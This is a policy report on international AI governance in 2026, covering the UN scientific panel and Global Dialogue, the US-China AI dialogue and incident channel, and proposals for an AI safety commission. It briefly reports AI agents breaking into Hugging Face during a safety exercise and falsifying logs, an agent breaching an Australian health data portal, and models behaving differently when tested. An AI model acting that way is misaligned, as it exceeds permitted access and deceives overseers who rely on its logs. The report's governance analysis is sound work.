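The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, but delegates don't adopt decisions.

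Both bodies have to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The Panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. UN officials run its secretariat, although the editing staff answer to the Panel on the content of its reports.

Paragraph 12 of the resolution is the closest thing to a review clause. Under it, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly places that review in May 2027, before the session opens. It also reports a view among experts that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution calls for yearly meetings with no end date, but it fixes a venue only for 2026 and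 2027. Governments could therefore let the Dialogue lapse by not arranging a third meeting.

### How governments voted on the Panel's members

The consensus of August 2025 ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote in the Assembly on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

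The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. China's representative wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The European Union stressed scientific independence. Britain asked the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank.

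The United States could not block the Panel, because the Assembly decides by majority. At an NPT review conference, its objection would have been enough to block a decision. Two American scientists joined the Panel despite their government's vote against it, and two Chinese scientists also joined.

### What the Panel found on safeguards

The panel's members first met in March and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. They said they broadly agreed with the text, but no member had to endorse every point.

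On safeguards, they found that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some leading developers now hold back models that exceed a set level of risk, but each company sets its own threshold and no outsider verifies it.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training, or may perform differently when it detects that it is being tested. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to evaluate, and tests of a single agent can miss how several behave together. The Panel concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that agents have already violated instructions in some cases.

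The Panel judged that developers of closed models have the most power to prevent misuse but do not prevent enough of it. A developer that releases a model for download can do almost nothing to prevent its misuse afterwards. Governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and voluntary codes, but they seldom measure whether these work.

Specialists already knew most of this. The Panel added agreement among scientists from rival countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs it, described the report as the minimum that all 40 members could accept. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as one bloc's propaganda, but it does not commit their governments to anything.

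At the launch, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to supply evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", at the Dialogue. The Panel's members still came close to one recommendation when they wrote that developers, governments and scientists need a more sustained forum for discussion, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option".

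### What governments did with the report

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service, reports more than 170 countries. The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, emphasised economic growth and AI adoption. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

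Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. But Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

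- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks;
- investment to close divides in computing power, data and skills;
- human rights, and especially the protection of children;
- wider international cooperation, with the UN as a place to organise it.

None of these obliges a government to test a model, report an incident or restrict a company. The Dialogue produced no prescriptions, though Ressa had expected them, and it has no procedure for making them. This leaves a gap in the design, because the Panel offers no proposals with its evidence and the Dialogue discusses that evidence without making decisions.

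Tanner and colleagues describe an expert meeting on 23 July at which participants complained that outsiders could see little of how AI companies manage risks internally. One found this more alarming after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's tests of an unreleased model. The Panel could write a brief about such an incident, but neither UN body could investigate it or require the company to explain it. The Panel's suggested topics for its first briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments.

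The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027. Under paragraph 8 of the resolution, the new co-chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. The co-chairs in Geneva could write a summary without anyone's agreement. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had urged organisers to treat the two meetings as one process and use the months between them to consolidate areas of agreement.

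### How the climate panel's advice led to a treaty

Supporters of the AI Panel often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Both panels assess published research. No climate treaty existed when the IPCC began work. It published its first report in August 1990, and that December the General Assembly created a committee to negotiate a climate convention. Governments adopted the text in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994.

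The IPCC's first report helped, but governments had begun preparing for a climate treaty before they read it. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the panel to review possible elements of a climate convention, and one of the panel's three working groups dealt with policy responses. In 1989 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme asked that preparations for negotiations begin. The Assembly then gave the negotiators until the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The advice led to negotiations because governments had asked for it with a treaty in mind and then appointed people to write one.

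The AI Panel has no such assignment. Its members may not prescribe policy, and the resolution does not mention a convention.

The two panels also differ in who controls the text. The IPCC's members are governments, whose delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments fight over wording, but a government that has approved a summary finds it hard to reject the science later. The AI Panel's independent experts finished their first report within four months of their first meeting, which suits a fast-moving technology. But governments have not approved that report, so they can ignore it more easily. A compromise would be to let the experts write their reports alone but require each government to respond in writing.

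The climate treaty also shows that a country that opposes binding limits may stay out when they are added later. Because the United States opposed binding limits on emissions, the 1992 convention set only a non-binding aim for developed countries to return to 1990 levels. Its parties did accept reporting duties and regular conferences, which led to binding targets in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it.

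### Other institutions working on AI safety

Three other efforts cover some of what the UN bodies lack. One is a network of government AI institutes, launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes have jointly tested AI models and compared their methods. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

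The network resembles the Group of Scientific Experts that developed seismic monitoring for the test ban, because its members do technical work together without judging whether anyone has broken a rule. Some members also have access to AI companies' models that the Panel lacks. The American institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But China is not a founding member of the network, whereas the seismologists' group included both superpowers. The Panel described the network, along with several other venues, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

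The International AI Safety Report is closer to the Panel's work. It came out of the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. The UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* records that the first full edition, published in January 2025, followed an interim one. The latest, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, draws on contributors from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, and has its secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio chairs this project too, and the Panel cites the report for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that by the time governments have clear evidence of a risk, it may be too late to act. Two reports with the same chairman and overlapping content may reinforce each other, but governments could also decide they need to fund only one.

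The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only binding treaty of the group. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, but can choose how. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

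The convention sets up a conference of the parties, which can discuss how to interpret the text and consider amendments. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign, but at the end of 2025 the convention still lacked the five ratifications it needed to enter into force.

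| Body | Basis | What governments must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assembly resolution | Nothing | Members' terms run until February 2029 |
| Global Dialogue | Assembly resolution | Nothing | Next meeting in May 2027 |
| Network of AI institutes | Voluntary cooperation | Nothing | Joint testing, new name since December 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Summit commission | Nothing | Latest edition in 2026 |
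| Council of Europe conference of the parties | Treaty | Protect rights, manage risks, report | Five ratifications still needed at the end of 2025 |

The conference is the only one of these that would have obligations to review, but it would include few of the governments whose cooperation matters most. China has not signed, and the current US government, which opposed even the UN's scientific panel, is unlikely to seek ratification.

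### Are these the seeds of stronger institutions?

Some of the history favours the UN bodies. The IPCC and the Group of Scientific Experts both began without power over any government, and negotiators later used their work. Governments could act quickly after Chernobyl because the IAEA had guidelines ready. An AI accident might create similar demand for an agreement, and the Panel and the Dialogue give governments a regular meeting and a common account of the science. Their universal membership also gives developing countries a voice they lack in the network of institutes.

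The objection is that a review process needs existing obligations to review. NPT and BWC conferences have struggled to add obligations, but when a conference fails, the treaties' obligations to give up weapons remain in force. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels were effective because they told governments how fast to tighten limits that already existed. If the AI Panel reported that safeguards had become much worse, no government would have to change any rule.

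The panel and the Dialogue might also grow through capacity-building, which governments ranked first. The easiest agreement in New York may therefore be about money, computing power and training. Guterres has proposed a global fund on AI, for example. Such an agreement could be very useful to poorer countries and might give them a reason to accept safety rules later, but it would not limit what the leading developers do.

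The location of AI development is an even harder problem. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent. A majority in the Assembly could open treaty negotiations without either of them, but the treaty would then cover countries with only 10 percent of that capacity. If China joined and the United States did not, the share would be 25 percent. The treaty would still be of some use, because its members could regulate foreign models sold in their markets, but they could not supervise most of the training.

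Other forums are also competing for attention. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. The United States and China have also opened their own dialogue, where they can discuss dangerous incidents without 161 other delegations present.

I think the Panel is the more promising of the two UN bodies, because its work would be useful to negotiators wherever they met. The Dialogue is more likely to remain a yearly conference unless governments give it a task. Under the resolution, governments have two chances to do so: the consultations around the New York meeting and the review that can begin in September 2027.

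### Changes that would show growth

Some modest changes would be easy to observe. In 2027 governments could agree on a text that names specific safety subjects, such as testing before release or reporting serious incidents. At the review, the Assembly could renew both bodies, pay for them from the regular UN budget and replace the optional review in paragraph 12 with one on a fixed date. These steps would make the institutions more durable without adding obligations for AI developers or the governments that supervise them.

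A promise by governments to report each year on how they test advanced models would go further, even if it was not legally binding. The BWC's parties started with a similar promise in 1986, but in a typical year most of them did not report, so an AI version would need a deadline and someone with authority to question the answers. Governments could also require developers to give the Panel test results and incident data in confidence, which would address the Panel's complaint that companies decide what outsiders see.

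The clearest sign of growth would be a negotiating committee with a mandate and a deadline, like the one the General Assembly created for climate in December 1990. Its value would depend on whether the United States and China took part. Higher attendance in New York, a longer summary or a more alarming report would not show growth, because none of these would require any government to act differently.

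## What have the United States and China set up for AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel through which each government could warn the other of a dangerous event. They have published very little about how the dialogue or the channel will work.

### From Woodside to Peru

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, and the leaders told officials to start work.

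Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. But the Chinese delegates treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thought they found the risk of losing control abstract because Chinese companies were focused on using AI in industry, while American companies were racing to build AI that could match humans at every intellectual task.

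The public statements gave little sign of this. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some press accounts describe this as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would go much further. The affirmation leaves room for AI to help detect incoming missiles or plan the response, as long as a human decides whether to launch. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept.

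Sullivan advised President Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they showed little interest.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Trump's officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos. Many people in industry and government saw it as a cyberweapon that could break into banks, government databases and healthcare systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

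Two later incidents showed how such a channel might be used. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites both cases in its account of the planned channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned of the danger if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a breach was not a deliberate attack.

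Officials had discussed an emergency line since 2023, so Mythos revived an existing proposal, much as the Cuban missile crisis revived the proposal for a Cold War hotline. Better trade relations may also have helped revive it.

The first formal talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had reported that they would be the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But China's commerce ministry said they were held as part of the eighth round of talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the lead negotiators as Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States, and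 says that US trade representative Jamieson Greer also attended.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Each government then published its own summary.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from the American summary, a fact sheet. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November 2026, and had agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese summary, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026),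 gives the same purpose and month for the dialogue and includes the same channel, but calls the technology AI. It adds that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence" (SI). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so what the administration calls an "SI incident" can be much more ordinary than the term suggests.

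The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials have kept saying "AI". The disagreement is minor, but it shows a drawback of publishing separate summaries. If the two governments later disagreed about something important, such as which incidents they had promised to report, they would have no joint public text to consult.

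The two countries also differ on where the dialogue should lead. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese spokesman said the UN should have a central role in governing AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

### The Shenzhen meeting and military AI

On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the AI dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a wire report on the speech, says he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres.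 Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is narrower because it covers only the start of a major operation, rather than every military decision that involves AI. It would leave smaller attacks to machines.

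The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is hard to say what either army would have to change, because a commander who approves a machine's list of targets within seconds is "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

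The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had previously argued that regulation would help China catch up. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He was also under pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

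### Did the dialogue meet again in November?

It is unclear whether officials held the November round that both governments had promised. Press accounts of Shenzhen describe the leaders' meeting but don't mention a separate session on AI, or any participant list or document from one. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the next exchange, or officials may have met privately.

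According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which the leaders agreed on in May, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The lack of a similar announcement about AI is evidence that no separate round took place, but it is weak evidence because governments may have more reason to keep AI talks quiet. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

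### How much of a standing commission exists?

The table compares what was publicly known after the Shenzhen meeting with six functions a standing commission normally has. "Unknown" means the governments may have settled the point privately.

| Function | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Named officials | Partly present | Bessent and He led the September talks, but not who will answer the channel |
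| Meeting schedule | Partly present | One round due in November 2026 and no later dates |
| Definition of a reportable incident | Unknown | No definition in either summary |
| Duty to answer | Unknown | No promise to reply and no deadline |
| Records | Unknown | Separate national summaries and no joint minutes |
| Power to propose new limits | Absent from the stated purpose | A mandate to exchange views on risks and benefits |

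The SCC, by comparison, had to meet at least twice a year and could consider proposals for further limits. Bessent has said that advances in AI will create a need for "new areas of risk management", so the dialogue could take on more topics, but neither government has published a procedure for adding them.

It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

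### Which incidents should governments report?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

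These thresholds would give different results for the events of 2026. Triolo's would cover the breach at Hugging Face, an American company, but not the one in Australia, which is a third country. Chan's would probably exclude both unless the intrusions did further damage. Neither would cover the unveiling of Mythos, which was not an incident, although it did more than any breach to restart the talks. Governments would have to discuss dangerous new capabilities in the dialogue, because the channel would carry only news of incidents that had already happened.

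Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has an obvious reason to report an accident, because the other side may mistake it for an attack, but no such reason to report its own attack. Sisson thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

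A government can also share only the incidents it knows about. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Delays could add up. If a company took three days to trace an intrusion to its own AI agents, and its government took two more to approve a warning, the other country would spend five days investigating what looked like a foreign attack.

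Triolo thought that the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. To show that an intrusion was accidental, a government might have to reveal how a model behaves or which software flaw it exploited, and the other government could use either. American officials are already wary of that risk. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors, though not the Chinese government, of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that hackers are using them in cyberattacks.

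### Is a small start worth having?

Several specialists think little more is possible for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson said even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead.

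Others doubt that talks will serve American interests. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, urged the administration to keep its expectations realistic. He doubts China's claims that it has little interest in AI with human-level general abilities and knows little about the risks. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China wins concessions by presenting itself as the weaker party and Washington later regrets the deal, as with Chinese entry into the World Trade Organization. This pattern is a stronger argument against negotiating limits than against an incident channel, which requires neither side to slow down and benefits both if it prevents a mistaken retaliation.

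Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. Trump has since approved the talks without giving up that view. After returning from Shenzhen he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the article, concluded that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to accept new limits that would preserve the American lead, although it could still benefit from warnings.

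Another weakness is that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. This put AI on the agenda of an existing meeting and brought it to the attention of senior officials, but those officials must also bargain over tariffs and chips. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses, either government could stop the AI talks too, even though an incident channel would be most useful during a period of hostility.

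## How could a standing AI safety commission be designed?

The American and Chinese governments have yet to publish rules for their dialogue and incident channel, but researchers have drafted versions of many of them. The researchers' proposals range from a voluntary notification channel to a treaty that would stop the most advanced AI development.

### Draft treaties and smaller proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI until someone knows how to control it.

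The proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could admit other members later. A technical body would monitor AI chips and propose changes to the thresholds. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. All the parties would review the treaty every three years, but only the council could amend it.

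The council would share the SCC's main weakness. Inspecting a suspicious site would require consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own data centres.

Other drafts give more states a say. *Article III* of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI risk, would let a conference of all the parties revise the technical annexes on an executive council's recommendation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides for a review conference at least once a year and an emergency hotline.

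Governments would also need to know when limits on AI should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight treaties and treaty systems, including the ABM Treaty and the NPT, and finds that none set conditions under which the whole agreement would end. Finke recommends a fixed term for the limits, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development could safely go further.

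Finke suggests letting a government leave the agreement on four months' notice, because a country outside it could build a large data centre in about that time and the members would have to respond. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice, so that a departing country can hand over or disable its AI chips under supervision. A government that fears a rival outside the agreement would be reluctant to accept twelve months.

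The smaller proposals impose no limits. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want the two countries to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts without discussing who was to blame. Both come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress recommends an "AI red phone" and a regular working group that would include scientists and companies.

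Some proposals are much broader. Asia Society's *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition* would put AI in the same permanent body as export controls, biosecurity and critical minerals. Negotiators could then trade concessions across more issues, but a dispute over minerals could hold up talks on AI safety. OpenAI has suggested linking the US government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad, including China's, but Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) notes that White House officials had earlier rejected global governance of AI.

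The proposals that name a model usually choose something other than the SCC. Scher and colleagues copied the ABM Treaty's rules on national technical means, but took their dispute procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Godek and Elmgren chose the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. In June, AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, proposed an agency based on the OPCW and the test-ban organisation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) comes closer, drawing lessons for AI from START's compliance commission, a successor to the SCC. The SCC deserves more attention because, like the US-China dialogue, it was a two-party forum with no staff or inspectors of its own.

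### How AI differs from missiles

In the SCC, a government usually had to explain the conduct of its own armed forces. An AI commission would often discuss what a private company had done, and that company's government might know little about it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI companies can change global security faster than states can write rules.

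Some reporting duties already exist. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York's law gives them about 72 hours to report, and China requires rapid reporting of serious incidents. But the American reports go to state authorities, so the federal government would need an arrangement to receive them. Asia Society adds that no single American institution is responsible for testing models, deciding on their release and negotiating with other countries about the risks. Authority in China is similarly divided.

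Satellites cannot count AI models the way they could count missile silos. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large training run does leave physical evidence, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. But the same data centre may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. A company can also copy a finished model, so discovering a forbidden run afterwards may be too late to prevent anything. Smaller clusters are even harder to find. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are far too small for a satellite to spot.

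Explanations can also reveal more than they used to. When American officials showed the Soviets photographs of an abandoned missile-defence site, they revealed little of military value. A company that explains how its agent broke into a network may have to disclose the agent's abilities and the flaw it exploited. Daley argues that even routine summaries of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that better AI may later extract more from the same stored data.

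### What to oversee, and who takes part

AMC Insights (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. An AI commission could meet regularly and still have no obligation to oversee anything. Elmgren and Koh favour a voluntary channel because governments would accept it easily, but a government could ignore it without breaking any promise. A cap on training would achieve more, but neither government currently wants one. A practical starting point would be a duty to report and explain certain incidents, plus one modest rule about how companies test dangerous systems.

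The definition of an incident would need to be narrow. If it covered the copying of American models or the sale of chips, every session could turn into a trade dispute. Before the September talks, a post from China's state broadcaster called for separating genuine security threats from technological competition, and the Center for American Progress thinks this distinction could serve as a starting point.

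The commission could begin with only the United States and China, which have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Two members can agree faster than twenty, but the commission would stop working if either left. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an agency of American allies, without China, more likely, and suggests using access to advanced chips to encourage countries to join. That agency could keep working through a US-China crisis, but it could not ask Chinese companies for anything. As a compromise, the two governments could make the decisions, and any country harmed by an incident could present its case, as Australia could have done after the breach of its health data portal.

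The cheapest way to provide technical staff is to draw them from national delegations, as the SCC did. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want senior officials to bring technical experts, and cite the 2024 Geneva talks, which stalled. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and China's foreign ministry run the channel, with support from the American AI testing centre and China's internet regulator.

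A joint staff would cost more and give each side another place to spy. But it could keep one set of records and write proposals before a crisis, which national delegations seldom do. It could also run joint tests. Daley recommends testing before negotiating, as the seismologists did, but in short cycles, since their work took about two decades.

### Secrecy, evidence and decisions

An AI commission would need privacy like the SCC's, plus protection for companies' secrets. But if everything were secret, legislators would find it hard to judge whether the commission worked. The members could keep their discussions private but publish the text of every understanding and the number of unresolved cases. Publishing a single text would also avoid a repeat of September 2026, when each government issued its own summary.

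Each government should be able to bring evidence without revealing its intelligence sources. The most useful evidence would often be ordinary records, such as the victim's network logs and the company's log of what the agent did. Whistleblowers could also help, and Scher and colleagues propose protecting them from retaliation and offering them asylum. The rules could let a government show sensitive evidence to a few joint staff members, who would report only whether it supported the complaint. This would work only if both governments trusted the staff.

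AMC Insights proposed in June that monitors watch power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and that unusual patterns trigger an inspection automatically. No government would then have to accuse a powerful rival. But if monitors watched 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, false alarms would trigger about ten inspections a month. Staff would need a simpler first step, such as a written question.

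Any new obligation would probably need both governments' consent, but either government should be able to put an incident on the agenda, call a session and receive an answer without the other's permission. The governments could also reverse the consent rule for inspections, so that an inspection goes ahead unless both vote to stop it. Neither is likely to accept this for military sites, but they might for commercial data centres.

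### Keeping up with AI

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. The table shows how much that length would grow between meetings if the rate continued.

| Interval | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
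|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency threshold change in Scher and colleagues' draft | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | SCC sessions | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | Reviews in the 2023 compute-cap draft | 3 | 8 times |
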